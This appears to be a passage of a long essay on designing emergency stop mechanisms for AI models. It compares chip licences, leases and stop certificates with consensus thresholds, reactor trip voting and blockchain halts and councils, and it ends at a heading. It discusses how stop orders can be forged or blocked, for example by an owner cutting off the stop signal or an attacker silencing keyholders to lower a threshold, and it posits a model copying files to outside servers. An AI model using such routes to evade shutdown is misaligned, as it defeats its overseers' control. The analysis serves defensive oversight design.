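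*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firmware updates might add licences to existing chips, with limits in either operations or clock time. Someone could renew a licence at a data centre with no internet connection by bringing the new one on a physical drive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licences as a pause button for governments and international bodies, and names forgery as a key risk. A forged licence has the same effect as blocking a stop, because it keeps the chip running.

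*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest argument for permission that expires. It calls expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block any "stop" signal. The paper also suggests that a licence could require a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If one signature is enough, the chips stop only when every government refuses to sign, whereas if all must sign, any one government can stop the chips by refusing.

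Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits into each chip. The circuits count operations and need no clock. Each has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence increases the allowance, each authorized operation reduces it by one, and the circuit blocks its part of the chip's work when the allowance reaches zero. A power cut also cancels any remaining permission, so a data centre that lost both power and network could not resume work until someone delivered new licences.

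Petrie recommends requiring a quorum to use the signing keys, so that a single theft could not produce unlimited licences. The keys also need backups in several places, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. The matching public keys would be built into the circuits, so nobody could switch the chips to new keys after such a loss, whereas the cryptographers' association could repeat its election after losing a key.

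To cope with network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or deliveries of storage devices as a backup. Such licences are suitable for withdrawing computing power from an owner who breaks an agreement, but too slow for an emergency like the Hugging Face attack, which spread within about a day. A company that used chips with these licences would still need stop certificates or much shorter leases at its data centres.

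The US Congress is considering less ambitious measures. The Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where exported AI chips are, but it would not make the chips depend on a licence to run. It is one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia had privately called the tracking feasible, although the industry's association had described it as "potentially infeasible". The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose periodic on-site audits instead of location signals from the chip (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

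### When a halt does harm

A lease that halts the model whenever a cable breaks could hurt a hospital that depends on the model. The outage might come during a storm or a cyberattack, when the hospital is busiest, and the model might be harmless. But a genuine stop order would also remove the model, so if the hospital cannot cope without it, the company has a problem with any stop mechanism that works. Leases make the problem more urgent because they cause more halts.

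The company can reduce how often the hospital loses the service by having A and B take over C's work when only C's lease expires. To do this, A and B need spare capacity and their own routes to the keyholders. This doesn't help if too few keyholders sign, because the leases at all three centres then expire together.

Leases also allow a warning before the model halts, which stop certificates don't. If renewals stop arriving at noon, C's controller can immediately tell the hospital that the model will halt at 12:10 unless contact returns. If ten minutes is too short for staff to switch to other procedures, permission could expire in stages. The model might lose access to outside servers after ten minutes, stop accepting new tasks after an hour, and halt after four hours. Gilbert and Lynch describe a similar approach to CAP, in which designers divide a system into parts that make different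 trade-offs. Staged expiry would limit a model that was copying files to an outside server, but not one that was giving dangerous medical advice.

Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" that determines what a chip may still do after its licence expires. It could allow any work on groups of chips too small to be dangerous, as well as specific workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a particular model with certain safeguards. The hospital could then fall back on a smaller, approved model. They compare the ruleset to a bill of rights because it limits the power of whoever issues the licences.

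The approval cannot be revoked. Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's dangers may become apparent only long after its release, and that nobody could reliably close a loophole in the baseline, because it would be hard to make owners install the update. The keyholders could not stop an approved model by withholding a licence, so the list cannot include any model they might one day need to stop.

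## Choosing unequal protection against forged and blocked stops

Forged and blocked stops rarely do equal harm, so a company may want more protection against one than the other. With a one-way stop, tolerating one more false signer means tolerating one fewer missing signer. The tradeoff is different if the keyholders must reach consensus, for example because they vote on whether the model halts or continues and each result is final.

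Most fault-tolerant protocols guarantee all their properties up to some number of corrupt participants and none beyond it, according to *Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus* (2020). Lamport's *Lower Bounds for Asynchronous Consensus* (2002) proposed separate limits for safety and liveness. Earlier work had covered only the cases where no failures were malicious and where all of them might be.

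### Two fault limits from one quorum size

Suppose n members vote and a decision takes T votes. As with the stop and restart certificates, any two groups of T members share at least 2T − n of them. If all the shared members are Byzantine, they can vote for both outcomes while the honest members divide between the two. Decisions therefore cannot conflict if the number of Byzantine members is at most

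f_S = 2T − n − 1.

A decision also needs T members who vote, so the group can still decide if the number of failed members is at most

f_L = n − T.

Adding the first limit to twice the second removes T:

f_S + 2f_L = n − 1.

These symbols appear in *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network* (Mazières, 2019), an essay by the designer of the Stellar payment network's consensus protocol. The table compares the limits for seven keyholders with those of a one-way stop.

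| Votes or signatures required | Consensus: Byzantine members tolerated without conflict (f_S) | Consensus: failed members tolerated without a stall (f_L) | One-way stop: false signers tolerated | One-way stop: missing signers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Raising T by one lowers f_L by one and raises f_S by two, because a conflict requires two quorums and both grow. A forged stop requires only one certificate, so raising T by one lets the system withstand only one more false signer.

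The two safety columns cover different attacks. With T = 4, a single bribed keyholder can cause a conflict by voting both ways when three honest members vote to halt and three vote to continue. But an attacker who wants a halt that no honest member supports needs four false votes. A buyer therefore can't tell from an advertised f_S = 2 how many stolen keys would halt the model.

No protocol can do much better than this table. Lamport gives the bound N > 2F + M for N voters, with a few exceptions in very small systems. M is the number of malicious voters the system must tolerate while staying safe, and F is the number of failures it must tolerate while still making progress. Lamport suggests choosing F < M if safety matters more than liveness, and M < F if malicious failures are rare but too serious to ignore.

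*UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) describes a system whose operator chooses u, the total number of failures it can survive and keep running, and r, the number of those that may involve false messages. Putting requests in order takes 2u + r + 1 machines, but carrying them out takes only u + r + 1. With a fixed number of machines, lowering u by one lets r rise by two for ordering requests but only by one for carrying them out. For u = 2 and r = 1, six machines agree on the order and four of them also run the application. Running the application takes fewer machines because it doesn't require choosing between competing orders. Controllers that obey a one-way stop don't have to make that choice either.

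*Optimal Sharding for Scalable Blockchains with Deconstructed SMR* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference the better rate can make. Its design divides a blockchain's work among groups of 72 machines, drawn at random from 1,000 machines of which up to a quarter may be Byzantine. Each group must remain safe with up to 57% Byzantine members. If a group also orders transactions, it can keep working with at most about 21% Byzantine members, and a random group meets that limit only 34% of the time. If a separate group does the ordering, the limit rises to about 43%, and a random group meets it 99.99% of the time.

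### Letting each client choose its own limits

So far, one threshold has applied to everyone. Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019), in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, separated the servers that vote from the clients that read the votes, and let each client decide how many votes make a result final. Their protocol for partially synchronous networks works roughly as follows:

1. A leader proposes a value, and the servers vote on it.
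2. Once a value has q_r votes, where q_r is fixed for the whole system, the servers lock on it and vote a second time.
3. A client accepts the value when it has received q_c votes from each round. The client chooses q_c, which must be at least q_r.
4. A server gives up its lock only if q_r servers report that they are not locked on that value.

A client can accept a value that the system later reverses only if every server in the overlap between the client's quorum of q_c servers and the system's quorum of q_r is corrupt. With seven servers and q_r = 5, a client that waits for five votes is safe against two corrupt servers, one that waits for six is safe against three, and one that waits for seven is safe against four. Each extra vote protects against only one more corrupt server because it enlarges the client's quorum but not the system's.

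*Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) explains how clients can accept opposite outcomes beyond those limits. Suppose five of the seven servers are corrupt. A client accepts "continue" after receiving all seven votes. The five corrupt servers then produce a valid certificate for "halt" by themselves. The two honest servers follow the rules, switch to "halt" and vote for it, so another client receives all seven votes for "halt".

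The remedy adds one more round of voting with a permanent lock. An honest server votes in this round only for results that extend what it has already locked, whatever certificates it receives later. Two conflicting sets of seven votes would now require all seven servers to be corrupt. Clients that wait for five, six or seven votes are safe against two, four or six corrupt servers respectively, the best possible values in the table. In a large group, a client can choose any point between (1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1), where the first number is the share of corrupt servers that liveness can withstand and the second is the share that safety can withstand. If more than a third of the servers are Byzantine, however, honest servers may lock on conflicting results and, because the locks are permanent, stall until people intervene.

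Neu and colleagues applied their rule to Ethereum, a blockchain whose servers already lock permanently on blocks they consider final, so users could adopt the rule without changing the network. On data from March to July 2023, a user who waited for 99% of the votes would have confirmed 95% of blocks within 30 minutes, 60% longer than under Ethereum's usual rule. The user would have been safe even if 98% of the servers were corrupt, compared with a third under the usual rule. But after a software bug took many servers offline at about 17:20 on 12 May 2023, confirmations that needed 67% of the votes resumed at around 18:30, while those that needed 99% resumed only at around 20:50.

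### Two controllers with different thresholds

The same idea would let controllers require different numbers of signatures on the same stop order. Suppose A and B serve the hospital and halt only with five signatures, while C runs experiments that nobody depends on and halts with three. A thief would need five keys to take the model away from the hospital, and the experiments could still be stopped if four keyholders were missing.

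This creates a failure that a common threshold does not allow. If three keyholders are unreachable and the other four sign, C halts while A and B keep running. C forwards its certificate, but A and B reject it because it has only four signatures. The system may then stay partly halted until another keyholder signs, even though every controller has followed its rule, every message has arrived and every signer is honest. If each keyholder is independently unreachable 5% of the time, this happens in about one genuine emergency in 270. With a common threshold of four, about one stop in 5,200 would fail, and the system would never stay partly halted as long as the controllers could exchange certificates.

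For the system as a whole, any forged halt takes only the lowest threshold, but a complete stop takes the highest. The numbers of false and missing signers it can withstand therefore add up to

(k_min − 1) + (n − k_max) = n − 1 − (k_max − k_min).

Thresholds of three and five let the company treat its centres differently, but they reduce the sum of tolerable failures from six to four.

Flexible consensus does not prevent this, because it rules out only conflicting decisions. If A waited for seven votes and C for five under Neu and colleagues' protocol, at least five members would have to be Byzantine before the two accepted opposite results. But C could still accept a result that A had not yet accepted, and Malkhi and colleagues describe such differences as common. These differences do little harm in a payment system, where a cautious client waits before handing over the goods, but a controller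 that waits for more signatures on a stop order leaves the model running.

A partial halt can also fail if A and B automatically take over C's work whenever C goes down, because the dangerous tasks then move to the two centres still running. A stop certificate at C should therefore disable the takeover. A and B could also cut the model's access to outside servers at three signatures and halt completely only at five. The hospital would keep its service, and a model that was copying files could no longer send them out.

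Letting controllers adjust their own thresholds is riskier. Neu and colleagues suggest that users could normally wait for 99% of votes and accept fewer during an outage. If A's controller did this, a thief with three keys could silence the other keyholders and wait for the threshold to fall from five to three.

### Members who deceive and members who fall silent

Both limits so far allow for members who might do anything. Many faulty members are less versatile. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, distinguish Byzantine members from "deceitful" ones, who send conflicting messages to cause a disagreement, and "benign" ones, who never send conflicting messages but may crash or fall silent. With t Byzantine, d deceitful and q benign members, they proved that consensus on a partially synchronous network is possible if and only if

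n > 3t + d + 2q.

With seven keyholders, the right-hand side can be at most six. The table lists every combination that uses the whole allowance.

| Byzantine (t) | Deceitful (d) | Benign (q) | Votes required at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

With five votes required, the group can handle two deceitful and two silent members at once, but only two Byzantine members. This works because a deceitful member who signs both "halt" and "continue" in the same round has produced two messages that together prove the fraud. The others then exclude that member and reduce the number of votes required by one. Once they have excluded both deceivers, they need only three votes, which the three honest members can supply.

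A silent member uses up twice as much of the allowance as a deceitful one, because to decide without one more silent member, the group must lower its quorum size by one, which shrinks the overlap between quorums by two. In a one-way stop, silent and deceitful members use up the same amount.

Excluding deceivers does not help against forged stops. A bribed officer who signs one false stop order has not contradicted anything, so the signature does not prove fraud. The bound is useful only if keyholders vote between competing outcomes.

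Researchers disagree about which faults to prepare for. Clement and colleagues expected silence to be more common than false messages in a company's own data centres, so they made it possible to tolerate more silent machines than machines that send false messages. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli were designing for blockchains, where deception can be profitable and owners watch their machines closely to keep earning rewards. Human keyholders are usually closer to the data-centre case.

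Clients can also trade protection for speed. *Orcaella* (Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) lets them choose between a result after two message delays and a better-protected one after four. The protocol needs n ≥ 5f + 3c + 1 members to allow for f Byzantine and c crashed ones, so seven are enough for f = 1 and c = 0. The fast result is then safe against one corrupt member, and the slower one against four, provided that three of the four do not try to stall the system. If more than one member is corrupt, a conflict may interrupt voting until the members complete a recovery procedure, which relies on a known limit on message delay. The two extra message delays hardly matter between machines, but they could add four hours if people had to sign every round and could take two hours to answer.

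### Stellar's preference and the case for reversing it

The Stellar payment network favours safety over liveness. Each participant chooses sets of others it wants to stay in agreement with, and Mazières argues that these sets should be large, even though that makes the network easier to stall. Researchers at KAIST in South Korea had found that the network could not reach consensus without two machines run by the Stellar foundation. Mazières accepted that this had been true, but reported that no two machines could stall the network any longer. He still defended the preference for safety, arguing that spending the same digital money twice does far more harm than delaying payments that take days through traditional channels anyway. He added that after a stall, administrators can each drop an unresponsive participant from their own sets, whereas a closed group needs consensus to change its membership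 list, which a stall prevents it from reaching.

Neither argument carries over to a stop order. A stalled stop order leaves a dangerous model running, whereas the money in a stalled payment stays where it was. The seven keyholders are also a closed group. If A's controller could drop missing keyholders on its own, an attacker could silence keyholders to make forgery easier.

Malkhi and colleagues assume that many corrupt participants would attack safety but help keep the system running, because they profit from double spending and lose fees during downtime. An AI company's officers may instead have an incentive to attack liveness by withholding the signatures needed to stop a model, since a halted model earns nothing.

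Neu and colleagues give another reason to favour safety in payments, because one inconsistency violates safety permanently, while people can restore liveness by removing the faulty participants. For a stop, this difference is a poor guide to which failure does more harm. The keyholders can restart the machines after a forged halt. A blocked stop might still succeed later, but by then the model may have copied files that nobody can retrieve.

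There are also good arguments for giving more protection against forged stops. A restart does not undo the harm to a patient whose treatment depended on the model. It may also be slow. If a three-signature stop is paired with a seven-signature restart, one bribed keyholder can turn a brief forged halt into a long one. The company may have other ways to stop the model, such as letting a lease expire or cutting the power by hand, while the hospital may have no substitute for it. If false halts were frequent, customers might move to a provider whose models were harder to stop.

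On balance, a low threshold for stopping the model is better if the hospital can manage without it for a while. With the earlier illustrative figures, three signatures are better than four unless a forged stop does several times as much harm as a blocked one, or a thief could get three keys at once. If the hospital has no fallback, a forged stop may well be that much worse, and four or five signatures would be better until it has one.

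Stellar's priority does suit the restart. If too few keyholders sign, the machines stay off, and the company has time to find the missing people or examine the repair. The hospital has to manage without the machines during that delay, so its fallback must last as long as a disputed restart might take.

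## Industrial trips and blockchains that halt by vote

Engineers at chemical plants and nuclear reactors have faced the same choice for decades, with sensors in place of keyholders. Several sensors measure one quantity, such as tank pressure, and the plant shuts down, or "trips", when enough of them indicate danger. Under two-out-of-three voting, written 2oo3, any two of three sensors can trip the plant. A sensor stuck at a normal reading has the same effect as a missing keyholder, and a sensor that gives a false alarm has the same effect as a false signer.

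An unneeded shutdown is called a spurious trip. The international standard IEC 61508, quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, classes a fault that can cause one as a "safe failure" because it leaves the equipment in a safe state. For a stop quorum, however, an unauthorized halt violates the formal safety property.

### Four ways for sensors to vote

Suppose each sensor gets stuck λ_D times a year on average, and nobody notices until the next test. Technicians test the sensors every τ years and repair any that are stuck. If the plant needs k of n sensors to trip, it fails to trip when m = n − k + 1 of them are stuck. Averaged over the time between tests, the probability of this is about

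C(n, m) × (λ_D τ)ᵐ / (m + 1).

False alarms don't last as long, because the alarm itself draws attention to the fault. If each sensor gives λ_S false alarms a year and technicians take r years to clear one, the number of spurious trips per year is about

k × C(n, k) × λ_Sᵏ × rᵏ⁻¹.

For the table, we assume that each sensor gets stuck once in 50 years and gives a false alarm once in 10 years. Tests happen every six months and repairs take a day, as in the example in Groot's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025). We also assume, for now, that failures are independent.

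| Voting | Failure to trip, formula | Failure to trip, per emergency | Spurious trips, formula | Spurious trips, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | (λ_D τ)² / 3 | 0.0033% | 2λ_S | 0.2 |
| 2oo2 | λ_D τ | 1% | 2λ_S² r | 0.000055 |
| 2oo3 | (λ_D τ)² | 0.01% | 6λ_S² r | 0.00016 |
| 2oo4 | (λ_D τ)³ | 0.0001% | 12λ_S² r | 0.00033 |

With two sensors, the plant has to accept either more spurious trips or more failures to trip. Under 1oo2 voting, it has a spurious trip once every five years. 2oo2 voting almost eliminates these, but makes the plant 300 times more likely than under 1oo2 to keep running in an emergency. A third sensor removes most of this tradeoff. Compared with 2oo2, 2oo3 voting fails to trip a hundredth as often and has only three times as many spurious trips. A fourth sensor reduces failures to trip by another factor of 100 and lets technicians take one sensor out of service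 while keeping 2oo3 voting.

Requiring a second sensor prevents nearly all spurious trips because technicians clear each false alarm within a day, so two rarely overlap. If false alarms went unnoticed until the next six-monthly test, 2oo3 voting would cause a spurious trip about once in 67 years instead of once in 6,000. A stolen key can likewise go unnoticed for months if the thief doesn't use it while trying to steal another. A company that relies on a threshold of two or three signatures therefore needs to replace keys regularly and investigate a single unexplained signature as quickly as a plant investigates a false alarm.

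A missing keyholder resembles a stuck sensor, because nobody may notice that an auditor has lost a key until a drill or an emergency. In two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, the chance of failure rises with the square of the time between tests, so holding drills twice as often would make failures a quarter as likely.

Most shutdown systems also trip the plant if certain parts fail or the power goes out. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* points out that this fail-safe design makes spurious trips more likely. Leases similarly halt harmless models when a cable breaks. Even in a plant, a spurious trip can be dangerous because operators can make mistakes during the restart.

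### Why reactor trips fail

Groot's formulas include β, the fraction of stuck sensors that fail from a common cause, such as a calibration error. If β is 5% rather than 0, the chance that 2oo4 voting fails in an emergency rises from 0.0001% to 0.025%, and common causes account for more than 99% of it. The fourth sensor then reduces failures by about 28% compared with 2oo3, instead of the 99% it would without common causes.

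Studies of real reactors found a similar share. *Reliability Study* (Wierman, Beck and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined reactors built by the US company Combustion Engineering, which trip when two of four channels signal danger. It covered the years 1984 to 1998 and estimated that the automatic protection system would fail between 6.5 and 7.5 times in a million emergencies, depending on the design. Common causes contributed about 99% of that risk.

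In the same study, Wierman and colleagues estimated how much it helps if an operator can also trip the reactor by hand. They assumed that the operator fails 1% of the time, so a manual route completely separate from the automatic one would eliminate 99% of the risk. The estimated reduction was between 13% and 78%, depending on the design, which implies that about a fifth to seven-eighths of the risk came from failures that would defeat the operator too. An AI company that adds a second way to order a stop could have the same problem if both orders pass through the same controller.

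These figures come from a model of how component failures combine, because complete failures are too rare to count. They are good evidence that common causes dominate once a system has several sensors, but they don't account for attackers, who can collude and choose the worst moment to act. Sensors compare a reading with a fixed limit, whereas keyholders have to judge whether an AI model is dangerous and may disagree.

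### Blockchains that stopped after a theft

People have had to decide whether to halt blockchains during attacks, and there is a record of those decisions. A blockchain is a ledger maintained by many computers, called validators. Validators have to keep approving new blocks of transactions, so the chain halts if too many of them switch off. Halting a chain therefore resembles letting a lease expire. On the Cosmos Hub, for example, each block needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power, so validators with a third of it can halt the chain by doing nothing.

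On 6 October 2022 a thief withdrew 2 million BNB, the currency of BNB Smart Chain, through a bridge, a system for moving assets between blockchains. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* valued the coins at about $560 million and reported that the theft began around 6 p.m. New York time. The chain paused that evening. Fortune (2022) quoted the chief executive of Binance, the exchange linked to the chain, as having asked all validators to suspend it. By then the thief had moved between $100 million and $110 million to other chains, according to a first estimate from Binance that ForkLog (2022) reported.

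BNB Chain (2022) explained that its team had contacted the validators one by one. The chain had 44 validators, 26 of them active, in different time zones, which "delayed closure". The stop came too late to save the first $100 million, so it was partly a blocked stop, although no attacker caused the delay. Requiring fewer validators would probably have made the stop faster. But no threshold for validators' votes would have prevented the theft, because the bridge's software accepted a proof that the thief had forged.

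The validators of another blockchain, Sui, froze stolen funds without halting the chain. On 22 May 2025 someone took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Validators froze $162 million of it, according to Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. wublock explains in *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* that they did this by ignoring transactions from the thief's addresses. Sui needs validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power to process a transaction, so validators with just over a third can block one. They could not freeze the other $61 million, mostly because the thief had already moved it to other chains.

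The validators froze the money without a formal vote, but they held one before taking it back. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* sets out the rules. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the currency that it and its supporters had locked up. The plan would pass if more than half of the total stake voted yes or no and more voted yes than no, so just over a quarter of the stake could have approved it. Voting opened on 27 May and ended two days later, with 90.9% in favour. A quick freeze followed by a slower decision about what to do next also suits stop quorums, because a freeze can be lifted if it was a mistake.

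The recovered money went into a wallet with six keys, any four of which could move it. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and OtterSec, an auditing firm, held two each. Any two of them could therefore move the money together, so no single organisation could take it or block its return. Cetus was to propose payments and OtterSec to check them, while the foundation would sign only if another signer was unable to. A company could protect its stop quorum from the loss or corruption of any one organisation in the same way.

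The Cetus theft was a fairly easy case for the validators because almost everyone agreed it was a theft, so it does not show how they would have acted on disputed evidence.

### Halts in 2026

Validators halted several chains in 2026. At the end of August an attacker borrowed more than $75 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain, against nearly worthless collateral. The attacker moved about $6 million to another chain before validators halted Cronos. The chain stayed offline for almost 24 hours, and the validators reversed every transaction made since shortly before the theft, including honest ones. According to White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, the halt was relatively easy because Cronos has few validators and the exchange Crypto.com controls many of them. The same concentration would make it easier for Crypto.com,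 or someone who broke into its systems, to halt Cronos without good reason.

In September an attacker took control of two applications on Neutron, a blockchain connected to Cosmos Hub, by winning a vote. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) reports that the attacker spent $20,199 on the tokens needed to pass the proposal. The applications held about $9.5 million. The attacker committed the tokens 12 minutes before the vote closed (Whale Alert, *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake*, 2026), which left opponents little time to respond.

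This was a forged approval rather than a forged stop, but it exposes a weakness in any rule that gives votes to whoever buys them. Requiring a large share of the tokens offers little protection if they are cheap, as they may well become when a project is winding down. Neutron had entered a maintenance phase in June. An AI company's keyholders are named people and organisations, so an attacker would have to bribe them or steal their keys instead of buying votes on a market. Still, the company should compare the cost of corrupting k keyholders with what an attacker could gain from a halt.

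Neutron then paused, trapping an estimated $5 million. Validators on Cosmos Hub also halted their chain, securing another $2.2 million. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that about $1.8 million had already reached the Ethereum blockchain. Cosmos Hub's users lost service for nearly 25 hours, although the attacker had not exploited the Hub itself. A hospital would similarly lose access to an AI model it was using if keyholders stopped the model, even for good reason.

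A halt can also come too late to prevent the damage. Earlier that month, hackers withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, from the Liquid Network, a system that runs alongside Bitcoin. The network halted only afterwards, so recovering the money depended on the hackers, who returned most of it, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Hackers steal $320M in bitcoin from Liquid Network, return most of it*. If a model can do its worst damage in one step, as these hackers did, a lower threshold for stopping it will help only if someone anticipates that step.

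| Chain | Amount taken or exposed | Moved out of reach before the halt or freeze | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain, 2022 | $560 million | At least $100 million | At least 18% |
| Sui, 2025 | $223 million | About $61 million | 27% |
| Cronos, 2026 | $75 million | About $6 million | 8% |
| Neutron and Cosmos Hub, 2026 | $9.5 million | About $1.8 million | 19% |
| Liquid Network, 2026 | $320 million | $320 million | 100% |

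These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the chains' stopping rules because they also depend on how quickly each thief could find buyers or move money elsewhere, and on how soon someone noticed the theft. The list leaves out thefts after which validators decided not to halt, and attempts to halt that failed.

Unlike most keyholders, validators also have money at stake. They have a reason to stop a large theft, because it can reduce the value of the currency they hold, and a reason not to halt too often, because users may leave a chain that freezes accounts or reverses payments. An AI company's officers might lose money by stopping a model even when the stop is justified, while a regulator might lose nothing by ordering a stop without good reason. The speed of validators in stopping these thefts is therefore weak evidence that keyholders would stop a profitable model as quickly.

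### The Ronin theft

An attacker robbed the Ronin bridge after getting enough keys to meet its threshold for withdrawals. The bridge connected Ethereum to Ronin, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators. On 23 March 2022 the attacker used five signatures to withdraw 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a coin.

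The bridge required five of nine signatures, and Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, held four of the nine keys. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attacker got into the company's systems by deceiving one employee. The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. In November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so one break-in was enough to obtain all five signatures.

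Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says that Sky Mavis originally chose a threshold of five because some validators were falling behind or getting stuck. The low threshold was meant to keep missing signatures from blocking withdrawals. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight. That would have stopped this attacker, but it meant the bridge could tolerate only one missing validator instead of four. If each validator were independently unavailable 5% of the time, the change would raise the chance of a delayed withdrawal from 0.0033% to 7.1%.

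A short wait for a withdrawal is usually harmless, so eight of nine may have been a sensible threshold for the bridge, but it would be a poor one for an emergency stop. Requiring signatures from at least three organisations would also have blocked the attacker, who had signatures from only two, and would have addressed the actual weakness more directly.

Ronin called its small number of validators the root cause and planned to go from nine validators to 21 within three months, and eventually to more than 100. As with keyholders, adding validators helps only if different people control them.

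Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the Ronin theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no system for monitoring large withdrawals. A forged stop would be much harder to miss, because the machines would halt and their users would complain. The Ronin case is therefore good evidence of how an attacker can meet a threshold, but not of how long a forged stop would last.

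### Emergency councils

Some blockchain projects appoint a small council to act in emergencies without contacting dozens of validators or waiting for a public vote. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council. Nine members can change the network's software immediately. According to Tally, a site for these public votes, seven members could also make changes after delays of three, seven and three days. The delays give users time to leave if they object, which partly makes up for the lower threshold. ChainSecurity has audited a proposal to raise that threshold from seven to nine.

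Arbitrum tries to reduce the chance that its Security Council members fail together. In *Security Council Members*, it asks them to come from different regions, time zones and organisations, keep the council key on a device used for nothing else, take part in drills, and be reachable in an emergency. The council needs signatures from nine of its 12 members to act. Varied backgrounds and a separate device make it harder to steal nine keys at once, and drills and availability make it easier to collect nine signatures. Spreading members across time zones makes collecting them harder, as BNB Chain found, because some members will always be asleep. If four members stay asleep, the council cannot act.

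The council used its powers in April 2026, after a thief stole $292 million from KelpDAO, a financial service on Ethereum and related networks. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council froze 30,766 ether that the thief held on Arbitrum. It changed some software so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name, moved the ether to an address from which only a later Arbitrum governance decision can release it, and then restored the original software. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the frozen ether at $71.1 million, about a quarter of what the thief took.

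The theft happened over a weekend, and the freeze took effect late on Monday night. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that law enforcement had provided information about the thief's identity, and that Arbitrum had checked the technical plan at length. These steps add to the time a stop takes, and a lower threshold would not have shortened them. Nine signatures were enough to save the money still on Arbitrum, but the council had no power over the rest.

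Several users who replied to the announcement approved of the freeze but worried about the council's power to impose it. One of them, Robby Greenfield, argued that the council could use the same method on any address that sends transactions from Ethereum, not just a thief's. Greenfield also noted that Aave, a lending service affected by the same theft, relied on a slower public process and could not adjust its rules in time. Other users asked Arbitrum to publish the conditions under which the council may act. A voting threshold is no substitute for such conditions, because nine honest members can still use a broad power unwisely.

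ENS, a service that gives Ethereum addresses readable names, limited its council's power instead. The council can cancel a proposal that voters have approved, but cannot make proposals or carry them out. Four of its eight members have to agree to cancel. ENS DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the service, says a higher threshold would make coordination harder, and a lower one would make it easier to misuse the council's power by compromising a few members.

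A false cancellation by this council is much like a forged stop. ENS DAO warns that an attacker who controlled the council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council, so it let anyone remove the council's power after two years. A similar time limit on a stop quorum would prevent thieves from halting a model forever, but would also leave the company without a way to order a stop if nobody renewed the quorum in time.

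The table applies the earlier count to each of these rules. It treats members as separate, which the Ronin validators were not.

| Group and power | Signatures required | False signers tolerated | Missing signers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin bridge before the theft, approve withdrawals | 5 of 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Ronin bridge after the theft, approve withdrawals | 8 of 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Sui recovery wallet, return stolen money | 4 of 6 | 3 | 2 |
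| Arbitrum council, change software immediately | 9 of 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Arbitrum council, change software after a delay (original rule) | 7 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| ENS council, cancel proposals | 4 of 8 | 3 | 4 |

ENS is the only one of these groups whose rule tolerates more missing signers than false ones, and its council can only block actions. This makes it the closest match to a quorum that can stop a model but not restart it. The comparison is limited because voters can approve a cancelled proposal again a few weeks later with little harm, whereas a hospital may need its model back within the hour.

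## AI stop arrangements analysed as quorums

Blockchain councils divide their emergency powers among many members, but most of the main powers to stop an AI model in late 2026, in force or proposed, belong to a single authority or company. Where a single keyholder decides, anyone who steals the key can forge a stop order, and the keyholder's absence can block a legitimate one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

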